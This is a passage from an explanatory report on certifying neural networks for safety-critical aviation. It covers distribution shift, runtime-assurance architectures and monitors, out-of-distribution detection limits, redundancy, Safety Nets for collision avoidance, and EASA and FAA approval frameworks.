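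Levy and Perl illustrate their proposal with an emergency braking system and a limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour of operation, but they report no measured result. RoMA gives a probability per disturbed photograph rather than per hour, so engineers would still have to convert between the two. gRoMA also leaves out photographs that the network gets wrong before any disturbance. A detector that misses one pedestrian in fifty but is very stable on the other 49 could therefore receive an excellent score.

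The first stage of the proposal doesn't depend on any of this. An authority that publishes an acceptable failure rate gives developers a definite target, and Levy and Perl are right that major AI laws do not contain one. If the rate is around one in a thousand, testers could use ordinary sampling to check whether a system meets it.

### When operation differs from the sample

All these methods assume that the inputs in service come from the same source as the inputs in the sample. When they don't, statisticians call the difference distribution shift. If a runway detector makes no errors in 30,000 independent landings, the limit on its failure rate is one in 10,000. But if engineers recorded all the landings between May and September, the sample contains no snow-covered runways, and the limit applies only to landings like those recorded. In winter, one landing in fifty may be on a snow-covered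 runway. If the detector fails on all of those, its winter failure rate is 2%, or 200 times the limit.

The failure rate of an unchanged network can also rise without any new conditions, if the conditions it handles badly become more common. Suppose a detector fails on one landing in 100,000 in clear air and one in 100 in haze. If 1% of landings are in haze, the average is about 1.1 failures in 10,000 landings. If the airline moves the aircraft to a region where 20% of landings are in haze, the average rises to about 20 in 10,000, about eighteen times as high.

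Engineers can deal with the second problem by measuring each condition separately. They can then weight the results to recalculate the average for any mix of conditions, and Levy and Perl include such weights in their proposal. This approach requires more data. If haze makes up 1% of the sample, the limit for haze is based on a hundredth of the landings and is a hundred times weaker.

New conditions are harder to deal with. If a share s of operation falls outside anything in the sample, and the failure rate is at most p elsewhere, the only safe limit on the overall rate is:

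(1 − s) · p + s

The network might fail every time in unfamiliar conditions, so s has to be about as small as the target. But engineers can only estimate s by observing the system in operation, and the 3/n rule applies to that too. To show that unfamiliar conditions arise in less than one hour in a billion, they would need three billion hours of recordings that contain none. A dangerous combination of light and weather that occurs once in 100 million flight hours has a 90% chance of being absent from ten million hours of data.

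Engineers also cannot confirm that a dataset is representative just by inspecting it. Galibert and colleagues identified more than fifteen factors that affect whether a dataset is complete and representative. None of the methods they tested could isolate even some of these factors, and all gave vague results that experts had to interpret. Generalisation bounds, as they point out, rest on assumptions about data quality, so a precise bound can come from a dataset that nobody knows to be representative.

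Ordinary software has the same problem whenever engineers measure its reliability. Littlewood and Strigini note that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody can convert a failure rate from one environment to another. But a program that correctly compares the altitude with 500 feet stays correct at every airport and in every season, whatever the mix of flights. Evidence of possible perfection therefore survives a change in conditions as long as the specification still holds, whereas a measured error rate may not. This is another reason the reply from DO-178C is hard to transfer.

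Levy and Perl accept that a material change in conditions immediately invalidates their certificate, and they propose a separate component to watch for such changes during operation. Cima and colleagues also say that any guarantee on unseen data requires checking that the inputs fit the development data. Such a check also makes mistakes, and to estimate how often it misses unfamiliar inputs, engineers have to rely on examples they already have.

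## Protecting the system from an unproved network

The limit of 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour applies to the aircraft, and a network does not have to meet it alone. Engineers can surround an unproved network with simpler, verifiable components and base the case for certification on those. The network can then remain unspecified, unproved and unmeasured, as long as the other components keep the aircraft safe whatever the network does.

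*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how an automatic system, Auto GCAS, saved an F-16 in May 2016 after its student pilot passed out during a hard turn over Arizona. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS then rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. It would have worked equally well if a neural network had been flying, because the rescue did not depend on why the aircraft was diving.

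### Runtime assurance step by step

Runtime assurance means keeping a system safe by supervising an unverified component while it operates. The best-known design, the Simplex architecture, dates from the 1990s and has three parts:

- A high-performance controller, such as a neural network, normally controls the system. Nobody has to verify it.
- A safe controller, or backup, is simple enough to verify but usually performs worse.
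- A runtime monitor is a separate component that watches the network in operation and triggers the switch to the backup.

Deciding when to switch is the difficult part. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't hit anything yet, but no controller can stop it in time. A state is therefore safe only if the backup can avoid a violation from then on. *Certified Control* (2021) describes the set of such states as the recovery region, and its boundary as the switching condition.

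Engineers can calculate this boundary for a car approaching a wall. Suppose the backup brakes with deceleration b, the network could accelerate by at most a, and up to T seconds may pass between one check and the moment when the brakes respond to the next. At speed v, the monitor must switch when the distance to the wall is no more than:

vT + ½aT² + (v + aT)² / (2b)

The first two terms are the distance the car could cover before the brakes respond, and the last is the braking distance from the speed it could have reached by then. At 20 metres per second, with a = 3, b = 8 and T = 0.4 seconds, the limit is about 36 metres. Without the delay it would be 25 metres.

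If the car is farther from the wall than this limit at one check, the backup can still stop it after the next check, whatever the network does in between. At the next check, the monitor either finds that the car is still farther away than the limit or switches to the backup in time. Engineers can repeat this argument for every check to prove that the car never hits the wall. The proof uses only the car's motion, the brakes and the monitor, so it holds even if the network outputs random numbers.

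ASTM International, a standards organisation, has turned this approach into a practice for aircraft, numbered F3269. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) is mainly for unmanned aircraft and describes the following sequence:

1. An input manager checks whether the sensor data are plausible and consistent with one another.
2. The safety monitor compares the aircraft's behaviour, the network's output or both with a trigger threshold.
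3. If either crosses the threshold, the monitor selects a recovery function, and a switch puts that function in control.
4. When the network's behaviour is acceptable again, the monitor may return control to it.

The trigger threshold is different from the bound that the system must never cross. In the car example, the bound is the wall and the threshold is 36 metres in front of it. If the car reaches the wall, the whole protective system has failed, not just the network.

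In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and other members of the group that revised the practice explain that if the network's function requires Level A assurance, so do the monitor, the switch and the backup. For every condition in which the network may operate, there must also be a monitor that can detect its misbehaviour and a backup that can keep the aircraft safe. Where either is missing, developers have to add it or forbid operation in that condition.

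This moves the evidence for safety to conventional code, which a team can develop under DO-178C. Retraining a network discards most of its test record, but a guarantee that does not depend on the network still holds. That fits ASTM's aim of letting developers upgrade the network after certification with as little change to the approval as possible. Developers still have to build the network carefully, because EASA does not let this kind of architecture lower a learned component's assurance level. Hobbs and colleagues also regard runtime assurance as a way to increase confidence in safety, not as a substitute for some confidence in the main controller.

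### The price of a cautious backup

The backup limits how well a Simplex system can perform. If the road may be wet, the engineers may only be able to guarantee a deceleration of 4 metres per second squared instead of 8. The monitor then has to switch to the backup at 64 metres instead of 36, even on a dry day. In a narrow street or a crowded taxiway, the backup might be in control most of the time, so the network's better performance would be of little use.

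In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026) try to recover some of this lost room for a mobile robot. They prepare several backup controllers in advance, and the system determines during operation which safe region applies in the current context. The robot can then use the most suitable backup instead of one designed for the worst case. In their tests, the system stayed safe when they introduced faults, and it protected a robot controlled by a network trained by imitation.

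Returning control to the network is also difficult. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) note in *Neural Simplex Architecture* that in the traditional design the backup stays in control permanently after a switch, so one brief mistake by the network ends its use. They add a rule for switching back and retrain the network on the situations that caused the switch. But if the thresholds for switching to the backup and back to the network are too close together, control may jump back and forth several times a second. Hobbs and colleagues describe filters that avoid a full switch by changing the network's command only as much as safety requires. Jäger and colleagues point out that such filters must solve an optimisation problem during operation and can also cause rapid switching.

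The backup doesn't always have to be proved safe in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that checks a planned backup manoeuvre during operation. The system passes on a new command only if a safe manoeuvre will still be available afterwards. Otherwise, it carries out the last manoeuvre that passed the check. Because of this check, even a second neural network can propose the manoeuvres. In one case study, groups of F-16s controlled by neural networks provably avoided collisions with each other, although the networks sometimes issued unsafe commands.

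These guarantees assume that the model of the vehicle's motion is accurate and that the sensors are right. Hobbs and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee becomes invalid if the real system differs significantly from the model. A wrong sensor reading can also cause errors in both the monitor and the backup, as it did in the flight-control software of the 737 MAX. The input manager in ASTM's design is meant to detect such readings, but it can do so only if it has other measurements for comparison.

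Some aircraft have much better backups than others. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a cargo drone from the German Aerospace Center that flies over unpopulated land. If it leaves its permitted area, the protective system ends the flight before the drone can reach a town. A passenger aircraft can't use this backup. In another of their examples, a learning autopilot for small aircraft has two backups, a conventional recovery function and the pilot. ASTM allows a human backup, but an aircraft with no pilot would need an automatic replacement.

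### Why perception is harder to protect

The monitor in the car example needs the distance to the wall. If that distance comes from the network, the monitor can't protect the car from the network's errors. Suppose a camera network misses a pedestrian 20 metres ahead and reports an empty road. The monitor finds no obstacle within 36 metres, so it leaves the network in control.

To catch the error, the monitor needs to detect the pedestrian some other way, and reliably enough for the function's assurance level. If engineers had a simple, verified program that could detect pedestrians in camera images, they would probably not need the network. Control is easier to monitor, because checking that a car can still stop is much simpler than driving it well through traffic.

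A different sensor can help. A radar, for example, can detect that something solid is in the way without recognising it as a pedestrian. But it may also react to a metal drain cover, or miss a person standing next to a parked lorry. A runway may have no object to detect, because it is flat and its important features are painted on. The aircraft can check the network's estimate against satellite positioning, but only if it has accurate coordinates for the runway. With those coordinates, it could follow a satellite-guided path without the network, as Garmin Autoland does.

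The remaining option is to monitor the network for signs that it is likely to be wrong, without knowing the right answer. Valentin proposes a certification framework with two main parts, this kind of error detection and a safer design of the network itself. Whether error detection can support certification depends on how many errors the monitors catch and how many correct answers they reject.

### How well monitors work on runway images

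The best aviation evidence comes from *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, which tests three monitors on a runway detector. The detector is a small network trained on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways. The test set has 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways. An answer counts as wrong if the detector misses the runway, reports a false one, or draws a box that doesn't match the true position closely enough.

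The first monitor uses the aircraft's position and attitude to check whether the aircraft is inside the declared approach cone. The second measures four properties of the image, including brightness and the amount of edges, and rejects the image if any of them is extreme compared with the training images. The third compares values inside the network with those the network produced when it was correct during training. The last column of the table is derived from the published figures.

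| Monitors in use | Wrong answers accepted, as share of all images | Right answers rejected, as share of all images | Wrong answers among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Approach cone | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Image properties | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Values inside the network | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together, the three monitors catch nearly half of the detector's errors, but they also reject 39% of the images it got right. The monitors reduce accepted errors to 10.5% of all images, while rejecting the same number of images at random would have reduced them to about 12%. When all three monitors accept an image, the detector is still wrong more than one time in six.

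Some of the rejections are intentional. An aircraft outside the approach cone is outside the operational design domain, so the first monitor is right to reject its images even when the detector succeeds. For images inside the cone, the other two monitors reject about a third of the wrong answers and a quarter of the right ones. These monitors were chosen to be simple illustrations of their categories, and better ones exist. Even so, the researchers conclude that the system would be available too little of the time for safety-critical use.

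The results were more extreme when they altered the images. With slight random noise, the detector was wrong on 31.9% of images, and the image-property monitor caught every error by rejecting almost every image. With a moderate frosted blur, the detector was wrong on 38.6% of images, and the same monitor caught less than a sixth of those errors. Both alterations made the detector less reliable, but only the noise changed the four measured properties much.

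### Predicting errors instead of looking for unfamiliar inputs

Many monitors look for inputs that differ from the training data, called out-of-distribution inputs. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) explains why this is only an approximate way to find errors. A network may handle an unfamiliar image correctly, so rejecting it makes the system less available. The network may also be wrong on an image very similar to its training data, which even a perfect detector of unfamiliar images would accept.

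Unfamiliarity is also hard to define. Valentin asks about new combinations of familiar features. If a dataset has snowy runways by day and clear runways by night, but no snowy runways at night, a monitor might reasonably accept or reject one. The right decision depends on whether the network can handle the combination, which familiarity alone doesn't determine.

Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, therefore trained a monitor to predict errors directly. They ran a person detector on tens of thousands of photographs and labelled each photograph by whether the detector had missed anyone. Their monitor compares the detector's internal values with a description of the same photograph produced by DINO, a large general-purpose vision network. It learns to make the two agree when the detector finds everyone and disagree when the detector misses someone.

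Without a monitor, the detector found 64.3% of the people in the test photographs. Zimmermann and colleagues set the monitor to reject 5% of the photographs in which the detector had found everyone. In the photographs that the monitor accepted, the detector found 84.5% of the people. With three standard methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs, set to the same false-alarm rate, it found only 65.1% to 65.5%. Most of the detector's errors were evidently on ordinary photographs, so rejecting unusual ones was little better than rejecting photographs at random.

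Training on actual errors helps, but the detector still missed about one person in six in photographs that the monitor accepted. In photographs with rain, snow or fog, the monitor only raised the share of people the detector found from 66.1% to 71.4%. The monitor is also a deep network, and it relies on DINO, which has 86 million weights. Under ASTM's approach, a monitor needs the assurance level of the function it protects, so certifying this one would raise the same problems as certifying the detector.

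### What a program can learn about the unfamiliar

Better monitors may still be possible, but there are theoretical limits. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) studied programs that learn to recognise unfamiliar inputs from familiar examples alone. They proved that no single program's error will approach the lowest possible error, as its training set grows, for every possible combination of familiar and unfamiliar data.

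A program can't always learn the best monitor from training images, because familiar and unfamiliar data can overlap. Suppose half of the training images are clear and half are hazy, and 90% of the images in service come from an unfamiliar source. If that source produces only dense smoke that looks different from haze, the best monitor accepts haze, rejects smoke and makes no errors. If the source produces images that look exactly like haze, the best monitor rejects all haze and is wrong only about the familiar hazy images, which are 5% of the total. The training images are the same in both cases, so a program can't use them to choose between the two monitors.

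A second theorem covers the case where familiar and unfamiliar data never overlap. The task is still not learnable if the program chooses from a set of monitors of limited complexity and there is no limit on how many inputs they can accept as familiar. For monitors built from standard fully connected networks, the task is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are so many possible images that the result offers little help to a project with a few million.

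Fang and colleagues also found conditions under which the task is learnable, for example when unfamiliar images clearly differ from familiar ones in both content and style. They conclude that nobody should expect one method to work everywhere. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, consider the negative results too pessimistic, because they require one amount of training data to suffice in every case. If the amount may differ between cases, several of them become positive. This helps explain why monitors often work in practice, but it is less useful for certification, because a developer would have to show that a particular dataset was large enough.

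More data or larger networks may not solve the practical problem either. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) examines common methods that use a classifier's own uncertainty or internal values to detect unfamiliar inputs. A classifier can be uncertain about a blurred image of a familiar object and confident about an object it has never encountered. Its internal values can also be similar for a familiar and an unfamiliar object, because it is trained only to tell the familiar classes apart. Li and colleagues find that the resulting errors remain with larger models, more data or combinations of these methods.

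Monitors can still be useful for specific, known problems. For example, engineers can measure how often a monitor fails to detect a dirty lens or dense fog. The limits apply to a monitor meant to recognise anything its developers did not think of, which they would need to cover the gaps in a perception network's specification.

### When false alarms become a safety problem

Making a monitor stricter reduces the number of errors it misses, but also makes it switch to the backup more often. Each switch has its own risk, so the rate of harm has two parts:

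(dangerous errors per hour × share the monitor misses) + (switches per hour × chance that a switch causes harm)

Suppose a landing network makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 hours, and the monitor misses one such error in 1,000. Missed errors then contribute 10⁻⁶ per hour to the risk. If the monitor also raises a false alarm every ten hours, and one switchover in 100,000 leads to an accident, false alarms contribute another 10⁻⁶. The total, 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, is 20 times the ceiling for a hazardous failure and 2,000 times the ceiling for a catastrophic one. A stricter monitor would reduce the risk from missed errors but increase the risk from false alarms.

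In this example there are about a hundred false alarms for every real one. If the backup is a pilot, the pilot will learn from experience to distrust the alarm. Aviation already has this problem with TCAS II, which according to Christensen and colleagues often issues false alerts, adding to pilots' workload. ACAS X should issue fewer false alerts.

How much a false alarm matters depends on what the system can do instead of continuing. An aircraft on approach can usually climb away and try again, which uses fuel and time. If every runway within range has the same weather, a second approach will probably trigger the same alarm, and the aircraft has fuel for only a limited number of attempts. A car can usually stop, but stopping in a fast lane may cause the collision the monitor was meant to prevent.

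### Redundant channels and shared failures

Engineers could also use two complete channels and count the system as failed only when both fail. If each channel fails once in 1,000 landings and the failures are independent, both fail once in a million landings. Three such channels would reach a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per landing.

The result is much worse if even a few failures have a common cause. Let p be the failure probability of each channel and β the share of its failures that also affect the other channel. The probability that both fail is about:

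βp + ((1 − β)p)²

With p at 10⁻³ and β at 1%, the first term is 10⁻⁵ and the second just under 10⁻⁶. The pair is therefore about eleven times as likely to fail as two independent channels. A third channel that shares the same 1% of failures reduces only the second term, so the total can't fall below 10⁻⁵.

The classic experiment on shared failures is John Knight and Nancy Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities separately wrote 27 versions of a missile-defence program from the same specification, and Knight and Leveson ran each version on a million test cases. Every version was right in more than 99% of them, and six never failed. But at least two versions failed together in 1,255 cases, because different programmers had made mistakes on the same difficult parts of the problem. Independent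 failures would have produced about a tenth as many such cases.

Networks probably share even more of their failures. Two teams that train different designs on the same public images have the same gaps in their data and the same mistakes in their labels. If the images include no snow, both networks may fail in snow. At a β of 50%, a second network only halves the failure rate. Valentin proposes training several networks to be different and combining them to detect unfamiliar inputs, but an error they all make would still go unnoticed.

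The case for independence is stronger when channels use different sensors. Low sun can blind a camera but has no effect on a radio altimeter or a satellite receiver. Engineers can examine such physical reasons for independence one at a time, as they do for hydraulic pumps and generators. Measuring shared failures directly is much harder. By the 3/n rule, showing that two channels fail together less than once in a million landings takes as much testing as showing that a single channel fails that rarely.

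The same reasoning applies to a monitor, which counts as a second channel. Its usefulness depends on how often it fails when the network is wrong, which may be far more often than it fails overall. The three runway monitors missed 52% of the detector's errors, so adding them reduced undetected errors by only about half.

### Safety Nets

Safety Nets store the right answer for every situation in which a network is wrong, which avoids both missed errors and false alarms. The design suits collision avoidance because the ACAS X developers had already computed the best advisory for each listed situation. Christensen and colleagues built Safety Nets for the simplified systems HCAS and VCAS, and their August 2026 study gives the most detailed results.

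They ran the trained networks on every listed situation and compared each answer with the original table. Whenever the two differed, they stored the situation and its correct advisory in a smaller table of corrections. In flight, the system works as follows:

1. It rounds the current encounter to the nearest listed situation.
2. It looks for that situation in the table of corrections.
3. If the situation is there, the system issues the stored advisory.
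4. If not, the system runs the network, whose answer for that situation is already known to be correct.

A poor network therefore makes the system larger but not less safe. If the network were always wrong, the corrections would be the whole original table. Christensen and colleagues looked for the network design that needed the least total memory. Three to five hidden layers of about 50 to 100 units each worked best, and larger networks brought little improvement. Training the networks only to pick the best advisory, instead of reproducing the scores of all the advisories, also helped.

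| | HCAS (turns) | VCAS (climbs and descents) |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40, with 3 hidden layers of 100 units | 9, with 5 hidden layers of 100 units |
| Situations the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Memory for the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Memory for the corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total memory | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

The Safety Nets for HCAS and VCAS would both fit on a current flight-management computer with 512 megabytes of memory. They are also fast enough, since an advisory takes less than a ten-thousandth of a second on a desktop processor and the system needs only one per second. Christensen and colleagues compare their total sizes with the 4,096 MiB or more that a table-based ACAS X would need (one MiB is slightly more than a megabyte). Compared with 4,096 MiB, the Safety Net for HCAS is about 860 times smaller and the one for VCAS about 18 times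 smaller.

This comparison is too favourable, because the 4,096 MiB belong to a much larger system than HCAS or VCAS. A fairer comparison is with a list of the best advisory for each situation in the simplified systems, which is all the Safety Net reproduces. At one byte per advisory, the list takes up about 2 MiB for HCAS and 35 MiB for VCAS. Both lists are smaller than the Safety Nets, which were meant to save memory.

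Much of the excess comes from how the program stores the corrections, which take about 280 bytes each for VCAS. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a more compact format would reduce the VCAS total to about 20 MiB. But engineers could also shrink the plain list to about 17 MiB by storing two advisories per byte, since VCAS has only nine. The networks therefore provide no clear benefit at this scale.

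The networks might save memory at full scale, where a plain list would be far too large. If the complete ACAS Xu had 40 parts, as HCAS does, with the estimated 1.2 billion situations in each, a plain list would need about 48 gigabytes. If the networks were again right in 99.65% of situations, they would need 168 million corrections, which would take up about 3.5 gigabytes in the compact format. The system would still need seven times the memory of the flight-management computer. Christensen and colleagues present their results as a demonstration of the method, not as an estimate for a certified ACAS X.

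The system rounds every encounter to a listed situation before it uses the network, so the network never receives an input that the team has not checked. This guarantees that, within the listed ranges, the system always gives the table's advice for the nearest listed situation. It does not guarantee that the advice suits the actual encounter, which depends on how close together the listed situations are. The original table-based systems interpolate between the scores of neighbouring situations, which gives a smoother transition than rounding.

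The earlier version, which divided a reduced set of encounters into 304,000 boxes, has a stronger guarantee in this respect because it covers every encounter inside a box, so the system doesn't have to round. The two best versions needed 122 and 218 megabytes for the networks, but only 162 and 39 kilobytes for the corrections.

For collision avoidance, Safety Nets answer premises 3, 4 and 5 together. The table is the specification, and the complete check replaces a proof. Because the check covers every situation in the table, no one has to estimate a failure rate for those situations. A runway detector can't use this method because it has no such table.

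## How aviation regulators propose to approve learned components

For functions such as runway detection, authorities need another kind of evidence. EASA proposes learning assurance, a set of planned actions to show that developers found and corrected errors in a data-driven learning process well enough for the model to meet its requirements. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe it as an extension of development assurance to data and training. Authorities already accept conventional software without a measured failure rate, largely because its developers followed a careful process. EASA wants to apply similar reasoning to components that learn their rules from data, and it also wants the finished component tested.

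### The W-shaped process

Aircraft engineers usually draw development as a V. They break the aircraft's requirements into requirements for systems and then components on the left arm, write the code at the bottom, and test the components, the systems and finally the aircraft on the right arm. The V has no step for training a model, so EASA and Daedalean added a second V in a joint report, making a W. EASA called this W-shaped process a key enabler for approving machine learning in safety-critical applications.

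For a runway detector, the process would go as follows:

1. **Requirements.** Engineers decide what the detector must do, how rarely it may miss a runway and in what conditions it must work. The requirements cover the model and the programs that process its inputs and outputs, which together form a "machine-learning constituent".
2. **Data.** They set quality requirements for the images, collect and label them, and divide them into sets for training, tuning and testing. They then check that the images meet the requirements.
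3. **Training.** They choose a type of network and a measure of error, train the network, and record the settings and software they used.
4. **Model verification.** They test the trained model on images it has never processed, including disturbed images and unusual conditions.
5. **Conversion.** They adapt the model to the aircraft's computer.
6. **Verification on board.** They test the converted model on that computer, and then as part of the whole system.
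7. **Independent check.** Reviewers confirm that the developers used the right data at each stage and that the claimed results hold.

EASA's concept papers set out what it expects from applicants until binding rules exist. They turn these steps into numbered objectives. The table lists the most important ones, as Bezzecchi and colleagues summarise them.

| Objective | What the applicant must do |
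|---|---|
| DM-07, DM-08 | Define the required quality of the data, such as completeness and correct labels, and verify it |
| LM-02, LM-05 | Choose suitable performance measures and meet them on independent data |
| LM-03 | Identify the training software and hardware, and qualify them if the safety case relies on them |
| LM-04 | Give quantified generalisation bounds |
| LM-06 | Show that conversion to flight hardware does not degrade the model |

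A test result that meets the required error rate may not be enough to satisfy LM-04. Suppose the detector may miss at most 1% of images, and it misses 0.8% of 100,000 independent test images. Hoeffding's inequality gives a 95% confidence upper bound of 1.19% on the true miss rate, 0.39 percentage points above the measured rate, so the developers haven't shown that the detector meets its requirement. With the same measured rate, they would need about 375,000 images to reduce the gap to 0.2 points. Bounds based on a network's complexity proved inconclusive for deep networks in EASA's MLEAP project, so applicants will have to rely mainly on large test sets.

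LM-06 matters because conversion changes the network. Engineers often round the weights to save memory. If the weights range from −1 to 1 and each is stored in one byte, rounding can change a weight by about 0.004. A unit with 100 inputs, each between 0 and 1, could then compute a sum that is off by as much as 0.4. Such errors mostly cancel out, but testing the unrounded model can't confirm this. An approval also doesn't automatically remain valid if the processor later changes. The developers first have to analyse which objectives the change affects.

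LM-03 is more lenient. Training software consists of huge general-purpose libraries that were not developed to aviation standards, and EASA prefers applicants to rely on it as little as possible and concentrate on the finished model. Its general policy on AI tools is similar. In a September 2026 paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) writes that a tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. Engineers can come close to full verification for a small network with a few inputs, but they can test only a sample of the possible inputs to a camera network, which weakens the case for trusting an unqualified training tool.

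### Limits by assurance level

EASA will initially accept learned components under learning assurance only if they contain no Level A or B items and were trained offline by supervised learning. This excludes any component whose failure could lead to a catastrophic or hazardous condition. Bezzecchi and colleagues attribute the limit to a lack of operating experience and accepted assurance techniques.

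The limit also happens to be near the point where statistical evidence becomes impractical. A fleet of a hundred aircraft could provide evidence that a component meets the failure-rate ceiling for Level C after about a year of failure-free flying, but would need about a century for Level B. If learning assurance fails to keep Level C components below their ceiling, regulators have a fair chance of finding out from service records.

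EASA does not let engineers develop a learned component to a lower level than the function it serves merely because the component is part of a larger system. In conventional designs, engineers may sometimes make this reduction because an independent component would catch the first one's failures.

Suppose a Level B landing function combines a neural network that processes camera images with an independent satellite position. The engineers might argue that Level C is enough for the network, since the satellite position would reveal any errors the network made. EASA's initial policy would still require them to treat the network as Level B, and EASA does not yet accept neural networks at that level, so the function could not use one.

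The policy therefore blocks many architectures that could make an unproved network safe. Caution is reasonable because developers can easily overestimate how independently a network and its monitor fail. But the policy is equally strict when the backup uses a different sensor and conventional code, where the argument for independence is strongest.

In its 2024 concept paper, EASA reports that aviation's high safety standards are leading some applicants to move towards knowledge-based AI, in which a program reasons from facts and rules that people supply. Most of the applications EASA receives are still for learned systems. The shift is evidence that certification influences the choice of technique, but EASA does not say whether the applicants who switched gave up any performance.

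### Rules and standards in December 2026

EASA classifies AI systems by how much they do without a person, separately from the assurance levels. A Level 1 system assists people, for example by warning them. A Level 2 system makes decisions or takes actions under human oversight, and a Level 3 system works with little or no human intervention. An alert that leaves every decision to the pilot could therefore be AI Level 1 and assurance Level C.

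None of the European rules written specifically for learned components is final:

| Document | Content | Latest state |
|---|---|---|
| Concept paper, Issue 02 | Guidance for AI Levels 1 and 2 | Published in March 2024 |
| Concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Adds Level 3, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI | Published in June 2026; comments closed in August |
| NPA 2025-07 | General requirements for trustworthy AI | Comments closed in March 2026; responses pending in September |
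| Second proposal | Applies the general requirements to each area of aviation | Still to come in September 2026 |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Development standard for learned components up to Level C | Draft, with publication planned for 31 December 2026 |

In November 2025, EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, a draft rule that responds to the European Union's AI Act. EASA expects the rule to maintain the current level of safety. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (AIN, 2025) reports that the agency wants to allow controlled experiments in lower-risk areas and planned a second proposal for 2026. As of September 2026, EASA had yet to answer the comments on NPA 2025-07, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026).

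The newest concept paper, Proposed Issue 03, goes further than the draft rule by exploring operations in which the human user is remote or absent (EASA, 2026). Approval of such systems may be far off. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, Andrew Mitchell of the flight school FTE Jerez says EASA expects no approvals above Level 1 before 2035, and none before 2050 for systems whose decisions people cannot override.

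ED-324 is meant to do for learned components what DO-178C does for software. EUROCAE is writing it with SAE International, which will publish the same text as ARP6983. The committee's slides, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave a target date of June 2026 and reported about 1,800 comments from the first SAE ballot. That date has passed, but the committee's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still lists the standard as a draft in early December, with supporting material to follow in June 2027.

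The first issue of the standard will cover only supervised learning that stops before the system enters service. Developers must still carry out the normal safety assessment, and they cannot use the standard if that assessment puts the component at Level A or B. The committee, which includes regulators, has not agreed on any guidance for those levels.

### The FAA and a network that recommends altitudes

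The US FAA starts from individual applications instead of a general framework. When an applicant proposes something that existing guidance doesn't cover, the FAA and the applicant work out how to show compliance, and the FAA records the agreement in an issue paper. In its 2024 AI roadmap, the FAA calls for using existing methods wherever they are adequate and starting with low-risk functions. It also warns against treating AI as a person, because responsibility must stay with the people who design the system.

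Collins Aerospace used this process for a function called Recommended Cruise Level, which suggests the best altitude to the pilot. Conventional software can do this but needs a lot of computation, so Collins used a compact neural network instead. The pilot always decides whether to follow the suggestion, so the function is at Level D, the level for failures with minor effects.

Collins worked with the FAA for more than a year. It chose the function for its low risk, so that both could concentrate on the new kinds of evidence. *Certifying the Future* (Evans, 2025) reports that Kyle Ford of Collins told a panel the company wanted to try out the approval process rather than offer pilots anything new.

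Collins submitted a white paper describing the network's design and intended use, including its operational design domain. In it, the company also explained how it had collected and selected the data and trained the network, including the tools and settings, and reported test results for accuracy, reliability and compliance with the function's requirements. The FAA accepted a method of compliance based on such evidence and recorded it in an issue paper that applies to several of its technical standard orders, which set minimum standards for types of equipment. The FAA did not relax normal assurance for the network on the grounds that it was a small part of a larger system.

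The issue paper settles how Collins can show compliance, and it is evidence that existing US procedures can accommodate a neural network. But the case did not raise the hardest problems. At Level D, DO-178C requires neither structural coverage nor examination of the source code, so the FAA did not have to decide what should replace the trace from requirements to code. Engineers can also use the conventional algorithm to calculate the right altitude for as many test flights as they want, but they have no equivalent way to get the right answers for camera images.

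The FAA has since sponsored research on a much harder case, a learned system at the strictest assurance level. The FAA's *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026) uses the Overarching Properties, an alternative to a fixed list of development objectives. An applicant using them argues that the intended behaviour is right, that the product implements it correctly, and that anything else in the product does no unacceptable harm. The last claim is difficult to support for a deep network because no separate piece of code produces an unintended behaviour.

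The FAA also has doubts about ED-324, because the draft concentrates on how developers build a model and pays less attention to the model they deploy. It wants applicants to set requirements for six characteristics of each system and show that the deployed system meets them:

- how closely the outputs match the expected ones in the data
- how the model behaves inside and outside its operational design domain
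- how large its errors are likely to be on new inputs
- how much statistical confidence the results deserve
- how much the output changes when the input changes slightly
- whether the data cover the whole range of valid inputs

Much of this overlaps with EASA's objectives, so the same test results could serve both authorities. The two differ in how much of the development process an applicant must also document and defend. Bezzecchi and colleagues, whose companies sell on both sides of the Atlantic, fear that duplicate certification could make learned systems too expensive to be worthwhile. The AIA, a US manufacturers' association, asks regulators to recognise one another's safety findings.

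### Embraer's runway-overrun alert

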